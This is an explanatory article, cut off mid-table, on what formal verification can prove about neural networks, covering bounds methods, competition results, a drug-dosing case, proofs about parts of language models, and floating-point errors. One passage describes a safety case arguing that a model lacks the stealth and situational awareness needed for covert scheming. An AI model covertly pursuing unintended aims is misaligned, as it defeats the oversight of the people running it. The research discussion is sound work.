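# What formal verification can and cannot certify about the capabilities and limits of AI systems

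## What a certificate says, and the steps from it to a deployment decision

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. Computer scientists began developing it for ordinary programs in the 1960s, and over the past decade they have extended it to neural networks, which recognise images, steer experimental vehicles and run chatbots. It appeals most where mistakes are irreversible, because a proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to try, while a test checks only one. Statistical methods can support a weaker but still exact claim by bounding how often a system fails. Neither kind of result is enough to decide whether a hospital or an airline should use the system, because that decision also depends on facts about computers, patients and weather that are outside any theorem about the network.

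A neural network computes a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Each of its layers forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which rarely reveal what the network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two tiny networks with the same layout. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and the easiest way to learn what it does is to try it. It returns roughly the larger input for (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), giving 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, but it returns about 10.06 for (−10, −20), where the larger input is −10.

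### Certificates, specifications and verifiers

A certificate is a checkable statement that a system has a given property for a given set or distribution of inputs under stated assumptions. The specification is that property written in exact mathematical form, and the certified region is the set of inputs for which a proof holds.

Bollig's second network is small enough to certify by hand. The specification here is that the output differs from the larger input by less than 1, and the region is all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10. The network's error over that square consists of three flat pieces. A flat piece reaches its extremes at its corners, and the largest error at any corner is about 0.85, at (10, 0), so the specification holds at all of the infinitely many points in the square. The proof does not cover points outside the square, such as (−10, −20).

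Larger cases have the same form. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the problem as deciding whether the output f(x) has the property ψ for every input x in a set X. Software usually searches for an x in X for which f(x) lacks ψ and tries to show that none exists.

Writing ψ down can be the hardest part. To state formally that an animal classifier labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, someone would have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore certify properties they can write down, for instance that small changes to a given picture do not change its label. This property is useful, but a classifier can have it and still give the picture the wrong label.

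A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a specification holds, and it answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never answers "true" for a false property, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use essentially these definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) specifies that a complete verifier must produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues describe the opposite case, a search for failures that answers "true" whenever it finds none. This search is complete because it cannot find a failure where none exists, but unsound because it may miss one that does. Unsoundness is much the worse defect for anyone relying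 on certificates, because an unsound verifier can certify a bad system, while an incomplete one leaves some good systems uncertified.

### Four forms of claim

People who want to know whether an AI system is fit for use ask for four different things, and different evidence would overturn each one.

| Claim | Everyday example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system handles every input in a region correctly | This lift stops level with the floor under any load up to 600 kg | One load under 600 kg with which it does not |
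| Failures are rarer than p, with confidence 1 − α | An inspector draws 300 smoke alarms at random from a huge batch and all of them work, so with 95% confidence fewer than 1 in 100 are faulty | No single faulty alarm, only evidence of a higher rate |
| The system can do task T | A locksmith can open this lock, and does so in front of the customer | No number of failed attempts, strictly speaking |
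| The system cannot do task T | Nobody can open this safe without the key | One person who opens it |

The smoke-alarm claim is a statistical certificate, which is an upper bound on a failure rate that holds with stated confidence for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. "95% confidence" describes the procedure. If at least 1 in 100 alarms were faulty, an inspector who drew 300 at random would find no faulty ones less than 5% of the time. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as types of formal guarantee, and adds that testing and simulation cannot provide one. The two positions are compatible, because test results support a certificate only when the inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Testing 300 alarms from the front of the warehouse would not support the bound, because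 they would not be a random sample.

It is much harder to prove that a system cannot do something than that it can. One success proves that a system can do something at least once, but a claim of inability covers every attempt that anyone might make, including attempts with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Researchers call the effort to bring out what a model can do "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a broad sample claim of inability, that the system is not capable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it.

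Google DeepMind published a safety case for a working product, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that the model is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The first premise is that such harm requires both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running. The second is that the model lacks at least one of the two. The argument is logically valid, so its conclusion depends mainly on the evidence for the second premise, which comes from evaluations on proxy tasks, or exercises that stand in for the real tasks.

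### What counts as a capability

Most claims that a system "can do arithmetic" or "can write safe code" mean more than that it succeeded once or earned a certain score. The later sections use the definition of capability in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026). The paper starts from a task family, which is the whole collection of tasks that a system may meet in use. It defines a capability as any summary of the system's responses that depends only on how it responds across the entire family. The family for addition is infinite because it contains one task for each pair of whole numbers. A benchmark of a thousand sums is a finite set of observations from which an evaluator tries to infer the capability.

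The choice of summary matters as much as the choice of family. Suppose a model adds correctly except on one pair in a million. Its average error over a large random sample of pairs is negligible, but its worst-case error is the maximum possible. "The model can add" is therefore true if the summary is average error and false if it is worst-case error. More testing will not resolve a disagreement between two people who have different summaries in mind.

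Wu and colleagues also define a successful evaluation as one whose estimate falls within ε of the true capability with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in a stated class. They study black-box tests, which use only a system's answers, and prove that a finite number of such tests is enough for some capabilities and not for others. They assume that the evaluator knows the full task family in advance and that the model stays fixed throughout, both of which make evaluation easier. Real evaluators seldom know the full task family. The second assumption doesn't fit a claim that a system lacks a capability "however anyone modifies" it, because that claim covers many models and the evaluator has tested only one of them. Wu and colleagues recommend that certificates state which assumptions about the task family they depend on.

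### From a certificate to a decision

A certificate bears on a deployment decision through an argument with four premises:

1. The certified statement is true of the network as a mathematical function.
2. The running system computes that function (the implementation step).
3. The certified inputs cover the inputs that occur in use (the coverage step).
4. The specified property secures the outcome that people care about, such as no collision or no wrong dose (the outcome step).

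If all four premises hold, the system will deliver the outcome in use. If any one fails, the certificate no longer supports the decision, though it may still be true. The following sections examine each kind of evidence and identify which of these premises it supports.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives a formal version for machines that act in the physical world. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, and an operational guarantee is a property of the real system in its real environment. The first yields the second only when the assumptions linking the model to the system hold. The survey found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. When the assumptions were labelled by subject, 53.8% of the labels concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a controller that misreads its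 surroundings can hardly act safely in them. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare even in work that used such networks. The survey covers only stated assumptions, so it cannot show how often the unstated ones were false, but it shows that readers of this literature would often have to supply the second and third premises themselves.

The implementation step can fail because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of the operations. The coverage step has a more basic difficulty. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) observes that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will meet in operation. The common substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, but a proof over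 those regions does not cover the inputs between them. For a statistical certificate, the coverage step requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. For a claim of inability, it requires the evaluators' attempts to be at least as strong as those that users and attackers will make.

Philosophers and computer scientists argued over the outcome step long before anyone verified a neural network. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which on 5 October 1960 reported a large number of incoming Soviet missiles. The radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. The program had worked correctly according to its designers' model of the world, but that model left out the moon, and a proof that the program met its specification would not have corrected the omission.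 Smith argues that such a proof compares two formal descriptions, a program and a specification, and that both may share the same mistaken picture of the world.

His smaller example is a factoring program whose specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14, which meets the specification. The programmer amends the specification to rule out 1, and the program may now answer −1 and −14. Smith wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". The term may be too well established to change, and he grants that writing proofs exposes many real bugs. But his logic is right, because nothing inside the proof tests the fourth premise.

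Certified robustness is a proof that small changes to an input leave a classifier's answer unchanged. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a mismatch between how researchers present these certificates and what the certificates guarantee, and that users' trust in the word "guaranteed" is itself a security risk.

### A dosing network

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, certified a small network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may let the infection spread. Every 12 hours, the network returns a dose based on the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

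The specification requires that the concentration at the moment of dosing, plus the highest concentration the new dose will add, not exceed a fixed safe limit. An automated solver checks this inequality for the network. A second proof, in a program called Rocq that checks mathematical arguments step by step, shows that a controller that obeys the inequality at each dose keeps the concentration within the limit forever. This is because each dose adds no more than the remaining margin, and earlier doses are past their peak by the time the next one is due. The two proofs strongly support the first premise, but Rocq accepts the solver's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole argument.

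For the second premise, a hospital would need evidence about its own software and pump, because the proof concerns a function on real numbers. The proof also treats any output below a small threshold as no dose, so the dispensing equipment would have to do the same. This matters when the concentration is already close to the limit.

The certified region covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kg, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. A patient who weighs 104 kg falls outside it, as does one whose infection has raised the white cell count to 25,000. A laboratory error in the measured concentration is a different problem, because the network then receives a value that is within the permitted range but wrong for the patient.

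The fourth premise is the weakest. The certified property is only an upper limit, so a network that gave every patient a dose close to zero would satisfy it while the infection went untreated. The concentration in the inequality is also calculated from a model that treats the body as a single container and assumes the patient swallows the drug, whereas hospitals treat severe infections with vancomycin by drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model's constants depend on how fast the patient's kidneys clear the drug, and kidneys can fail during treatment. Sirman and colleagues chose the simple model to keep the proof manageable. They trained the network to show that their method works from end to end, and did not evaluate how well the network doses. A hospital that wanted to use such a controller would have to get evidence about its dosing from patients.

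## Proofs about a single network: how they are made and how far they reach

Every verifier takes a network and a specification. Most now read the network from a file in the standard ONNX format and the specification from a file written in the VNN-LIB language. The specification describes a failure by setting limits on the inputs and defining a bad output. For an image classifier, the limits might allow each pixel to differ from a given picture by at most ε, and an output might count as bad if another label scores at least as high as the original. A proof shows that no input within the limits produces a bad output.

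A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Let

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The largest possible y is 2, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Suppose that someone wants a proof that y never exceeds 3.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

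Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each unit, one layer at a time. To find the smallest value of a weighted sum, it combines the positive weights with the smallest inputs and the negative weights with the largest, and it does the reverse to find the largest value. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 3. The first unit reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and the second only when x2 is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two units as independent.

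Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. To spread a computation over two graphics processors (GPUs), Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to replace some tighter bounds inside a network with interval bounds. This moved the final bounds of a small four-layer network by up to 5.6 and those of a six-layer network by up to 792.

A method called CROWN instead bounds each output by a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative value l and a positive value u. The graph of ReLU then lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both hidden units gives

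y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the property. The x2 terms cancel because linear bounds keep track of which inputs each unit depends on.

Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU graph, so any of these lines can serve as a lower bound. A slope of 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x1, which shows only that y is at least −2, while a slope of 0 for both gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. The extension α-CROWN tunes the slope for each unit with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

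### Splitting into cases

Now suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. This is also true, but the linear bound stops at 3, and a verifier with nothing else to try would have to answer "unknown". Branch and bound gets further by dividing the problem according to which units are active, meaning that they pass on a positive number:

1. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 is 0, and the line for h2 gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
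2. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 is exactly x1 + x2, but the bound on y is still 3, so this case needs another split.
   - If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, both units are active and y = 2x1 ≤ 2.
   - If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, only the first is active and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Every case gives at most 2, so the verifier has proved the property and found the true maximum. Each split also supplies a constraint, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, that can tighten later bounds. β-CROWN adds an adjustable multiple of that constraint to the linear bound, so it does not need to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case. A GPU can then work on thousands of cases at once. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques.

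Splitting a proof into cases can produce too many to check. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a unit stable if its input cannot change sign anywhere in the region. A stable unit behaves as a linear function there, so it needs no split. Each unstable unit loosens the bounds and may need one. Fifty unstable units allow up to 2^50 combinations, about a thousand trillion. Good bounds rule out most combinations early, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Small regions are much easier to certify than large ones because fewer units can change sign inside them.

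Exact solvers from other fields can also handle the whole verification problem. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For verification, each unstable unit gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. For the first hidden unit, with z = x1 + x2, the inequalities are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z, h1 ≤ 2a and h1 ≤ z + 2(1 − a). Setting a to 1 forces h1 to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces h1 to be 0. If the solver temporarily lets a take fractional values, the largest h1 the inequalities allow is z/2 + 1, which is the same line CROWN uses. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical search with arithmetic. It guesses which units are active and checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. One such tool, NeuralSAT, records impossible combinations of unit states and skips every later case that contains them.

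Memory sets another limit. The weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has computed anything. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried dividing only the storage of the weights between two GPUs. The bounds stayed identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. But once case splitting began, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights will not by itself make it possible to verify much larger networks.

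### What the tools could do in 2026

The best public measure of these methods is a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A tool can therefore score 100 on a benchmark without answering every question in it.

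The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 and has won every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by directing an AI coding agent, Claude Code. PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5) followed. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The next section covers such errors.

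Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a simple tool, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had already removed the questions that simple linear bounds could answer. Even so, the result suggests that most of the difficult proofs depend on splitting.

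The 94% figure applies to the competition's questions, which researchers chose with the tools' abilities in mind. Entrants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track. The kind of region that the questions cover is what matters for deployment.

| Benchmark | Size of the networks | Region in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Cersyve, safety conditions for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Every state within the task's limits, in 2 to 6 dimensions |
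| ACAS Xu, advice on avoiding aircraft collisions | 45 networks of 300 neurons each | Ranges of five quantities that describe the aircraft |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| MetaRoom, recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera shifts of about 0.01 mm, or turns of about 0.00025° |
| VGG-16, recognising objects in photographs | 138 million parameters | Changes to selected pixels, from a single one to all of them |

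The smallest networks are verified over the most useful regions. The Cersyve specifications cover the whole space in which the controller operates, so a proof there completes much of the coverage step, provided that the model of the controlled machine is accurate. The ten properties for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots or autopilots to turn, cover broad ranges of flight conditions. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, individual checks took from seconds to days and some never finished, whereas the 2026 tools had 116 seconds for each.

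VGG-16's parameter count makes proofs about the network look stronger than they are. The benchmark's designer chose the pixels to alter at random and in advance, so a proof about two altered pixels covers only that pair, out of about 1.26 billion possible pairs in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. If an attacker can choose the pixels, the relevant property is the stronger one that no choice of up to k pixels changes the label. Das and colleagues describe this property as a large family of separate verification problems for each picture.

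The MetaRoom regions are narrower still. A moving robot's camera shifts by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre, so a single proof covers almost none of the views the camera will have. The vision transformers also differ greatly from those in commercial use. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one standard component with an easier one to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% and 62% of their test pictures correctly.

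### Certified accuracy, and accuracy

Researchers can make networks easier to certify by including the verifier's bounds in training, so that the network learns to keep them tight. Certified accuracy measures the result as the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the label. Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so "2/255" means that every value may change by up to 2.

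| Data and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

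The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or about 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, those questions alone took nearly 35 days of running time.

The timeouts also affect how to read the other columns. At 2/255, the normal network's certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points below its standard accuracy. Timeouts can explain at most 6.6 of those points, so for at least 10.9% of the test images an allowed change turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The share of images on which the network is both right and stable is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two, and no one can tell until a verifier settles the remaining images. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 8/255 the gap is larger and there are few timeouts,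 so the gap is mainly due to the networks' lack of robustness.

A locally robust answer may still be wrong. For a picture x0, local robustness requires that f(x) = f(x0) for every x in the region, where f(x0) is the network's own answer, not the true label. A program that calls every picture a cat is therefore perfectly robust. Certified accuracy also measures correctness, but it relies on labels that people, not the verifier, gave the test pictures.

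Photographs seen in use have no such labels, so a proof about one does not show whether the network's answer is right. The normal CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of its test pictures, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. Certified accuracy gives only a statistical expectation for new pictures. If they resemble the test set, the 2/255 network will give a correct and provably stable answer for about 66% of them. Assuming that resemblance is the coverage step again, and no proof about individual test pictures supports it.

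### Parts of language models

Language models are harder to verify. A transformer, the standard design, alternates between attention layers, which let each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on the others, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward layers resemble the networks described so far. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear bounds on a product tend to be loose, and softmax makes each weight depend on every score.

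The largest language models with proofs about their components appear to have between one and three billion parameters, and each proof concerns a single layer. *BlockCert* (2025) includes certified bounds on how much the output of some feed-forward layers in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, can change for a given small change in input. Its claims about a whole model combine such bounds with errors measured on test prompts and with further assumptions, and the paper states that they are not guaranteed to hold for all possible inputs.

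Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a result more directly related to safety. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Because individual units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, researchers often train a simpler stand-in for a layer, in which only a few units are active at a time and each has a readable label. They then use the labels to interpret what the model is doing. In one of the paper's examples, a request produced labels about cultivating a pathogen, but a light paraphrase of it produced labels about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the labels would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

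To test whether a stand-in matches its layer, researchers feed both the same input and subtract one output from the other. A verifier then looks for the smallest δ for which it can prove that every component of the difference stays between −δ and δ throughout the region. Attacks that try to make the difference large give a lower limit on how large it can get. For one early layer of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the proved value was below 1. This is not very reassuring, since paraphrasing shifts the model's own internal values by similar amounts. Both the proved limit and the lower limit from attacks rise in later layers, so the mismatch does get worse there, and loose bounds don't explain the increase.

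Retraining a stand-in with the verifier's bounds in its training objective cut the proved limit by about 90% at one middle layer. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 under every allowed change. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changes for 21% of the lightest paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff report that the method also works on stand-ins for layers of four larger models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters.

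To define the region for their proof, Ladner and Althoff ran sample paraphrases through the model, recorded the internal values at each layer, and took the smallest convex set that contained them. The proof covers that whole set, but they did not prove that every paraphrase produces values inside it. They propose to close this gap by showing that the outputs of each block of the model always fall within the certified region of the next. At one layer of GPT-2, the region is still about five times too small for this.

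For attention, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents sets in a way that keeps products exact and preserves the rule that attention weights add up to 1. A small example in the paper shows why the rule helps. Three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But if the weights add up to 1, the second is at most 0.3, because the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2. The first token therefore always gets more attention than the second.

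Zhang and colleagues asked whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same when each number in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, changes by up to 0.001. In the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), they certified 70.2% of cases, while attacks showed that at most 72.7% could be stable. In the second layer, they certified 47.9%, against a ceiling of 78.1%. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), they certified 41.1% for changes of up to 0.0005, against a ceiling of 90.9%, taking about 45 minutes per sample.

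Only the first-layer results are strictly proofs. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They searched 450 combinations of input and region size for counterexamples and found none. This is good evidence, but the true error could still exceed the estimate. The same limitation applies to their results on whole-model output, in which GPT-2's top-ranked next token scored higher than its 19 closest alternatives throughout the region in 45 of 50 cases, and higher than the rest of the vocabulary in 20 of 50.

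The regions are also very small in terms of language. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token replacement. The certified region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so even correcting a spelling mistake takes the input outside it.

The certificates can still correct an account of how a model works. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. On 60 test sentences with changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's main target in every case and the other's in only 1.7% of cases, so the label fits one head much more reliably than the other.

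### Proofs that use an understanding of the mechanism

The methods described so far work through a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of what that arithmetic is for. Someone who knows how the network solves its task might find a much shorter proof. Jason Gross and colleagues explored this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe the paper as the formal work closest to their own.

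A compact proof establishes a claim about average performance, for instance that the network answers at least 90% of all possible inputs correctly. For a small enough task, running the network on every input would prove this. Four numbers, each from 0 to 63, form about 16.8 million sequences, and every extra number multiplies the total by 64. If the network works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can instead bound how much the smaller number in each pair of unequal numbers could disturb the answer, which takes roughly 2,000 calculations. Counting the sequences in which no disturbance is large enough to change the answer gives a lower limit on accuracy.

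Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. They also found that the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is accumulated error. Wherever the explanation does not quite fit the weights, the proof must assume the worst about the remainder, and these assumptions add up. Average performance is easier to certify than perfect performance because some failures are allowed, but certifying it requires an exact distribution of inputs. "All sequences of four numbers, equally likely" is such a distribution, but no one has written one down for the questions people put to a chatbot.

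*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proof for a related task, finding the circuit responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that reproduces the behaviour when the other parts are held at fixed values. The usual method removes parts one by one and keeps each removal if the output stays close to the original on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues keep a removal only if a verifier proves that the output stays close throughout a region around the samples. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs.

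The tests used small image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the usual method took about a quarter of a second and found circuits with 16 filters on average, but only 46.5% of those circuits stayed close to the full network throughout the region. The certified method took about 50 minutes and kept 19 filters, and all of its circuits stayed close, which its construction guarantees. For a network that processes images from a taxiing aircraft, only 9.5% of the usual method's circuits stayed close. These are worst-case results over small regions, unlike the averages in compact proofs.

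Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means to call a circuit minimal, since unnecessary parts make a circuit less useful as an explanation. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should output x2. It combines three parts by "exclusive or", which cancels a pair of equal values. One part carries x2 and the other two both carry x1. Removing any single part gives wrong answers, so a search that tests one removal at a time would keep all three. But the two copies of x1 cancel, so removing both leaves a correct circuit with one part.

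They prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this trap if adding parts to a valid circuit can never make it invalid. Ordinary tests on samples do not guarantee this condition. A stricter test does, by requiring the circuit to stay close to the network for every nearby input and for a wide enough range of values in the parts left out. A circuit that passes describes the network's behaviour in that region faithfully and compactly, including any mistakes the network makes there.

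## Experiments that test the verifiers and the running code

The proofs in the previous section are about networks as mathematical functions. The verifiers that produce them are computer programs, and a bug can cause a verifier to certify a false statement. Even if a certified statement is true, the machine that runs the network may compute a slightly different function. Researchers have looked for both problems, using networks designed to mislead verifiers and questions whose answers they already knew.

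### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The 64-bit format, called double precision, keeps 53 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), but just above that it can hold only the even ones.

The sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 1, but a machine that computes it from left to right in double precision gets 0, because the format cannot hold 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. If the machine computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 instead, nothing is rounded and the answer is 1. Single precision, the 32-bit format, has the same problem at 2^24, or about 17 million. It gives 0 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

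Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On a GPU, which splits each sum among many processors, the order can even change between runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ONNX file does not contain enough of these details to determine what the running program will compute.

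Many verifiers allow for rounding, but only in their own calculations. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the bounds always contain the exact mathematical value. The bounds can still miss the value that the deployed machine returns. For example, a verifier that adds in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 has nothing to round, so both its bounds are 1 and it reports that the sum is at least 1. A machine that adds in the order 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 returns 0. If the verifier had used the machine's order, it would have placed 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and its final bounds would have been 0 and 2, which cover both answers.

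Szász and colleagues prove general versions of this. They treat a deployed network's output as the set of all values the machine might return, and require the specification to hold for all of them. Interval arithmetic meets this standard if it follows the machine's order of operations, precision and rounding. If the machine may add in any order, a verifier that picks one order can get bounds that miss a possible output. Adding the largest numbers first does not reliably solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. The linear bounds used by CROWN have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed machine would still round.

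### Networks whose accuracy depends on the machine

To test whether real verifiers fail in this way, Szász and colleagues started with a small network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They made five altered versions, each designed to work normally in some computing environments and give wrong answers in others. Two are sensitive to numerical precision and three to the order of operations. The change in behaviour depends only on the environment, not on the picture.

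Each of the first two networks classified 98.11% of the test pictures correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other, with the same weights. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the 0.11% score was by design.

The researchers tested the other three networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two processors (a CPU and a GPU) and two batch sizes (one picture and ten). One network's accuracy fell to 0.11% in five of the eight. With PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

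The researchers then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers, including three of β-CROWN, on the first 100 MNIST test pictures. Each network gives wrong answers under some way of doing the arithmetic, so a verifier that is sound for every deployment should not have certified any of the pictures.

| Altered network | Environments in which accuracy fell to 0.11% | Configurations that correctly certified no picture |
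|---|---|---|
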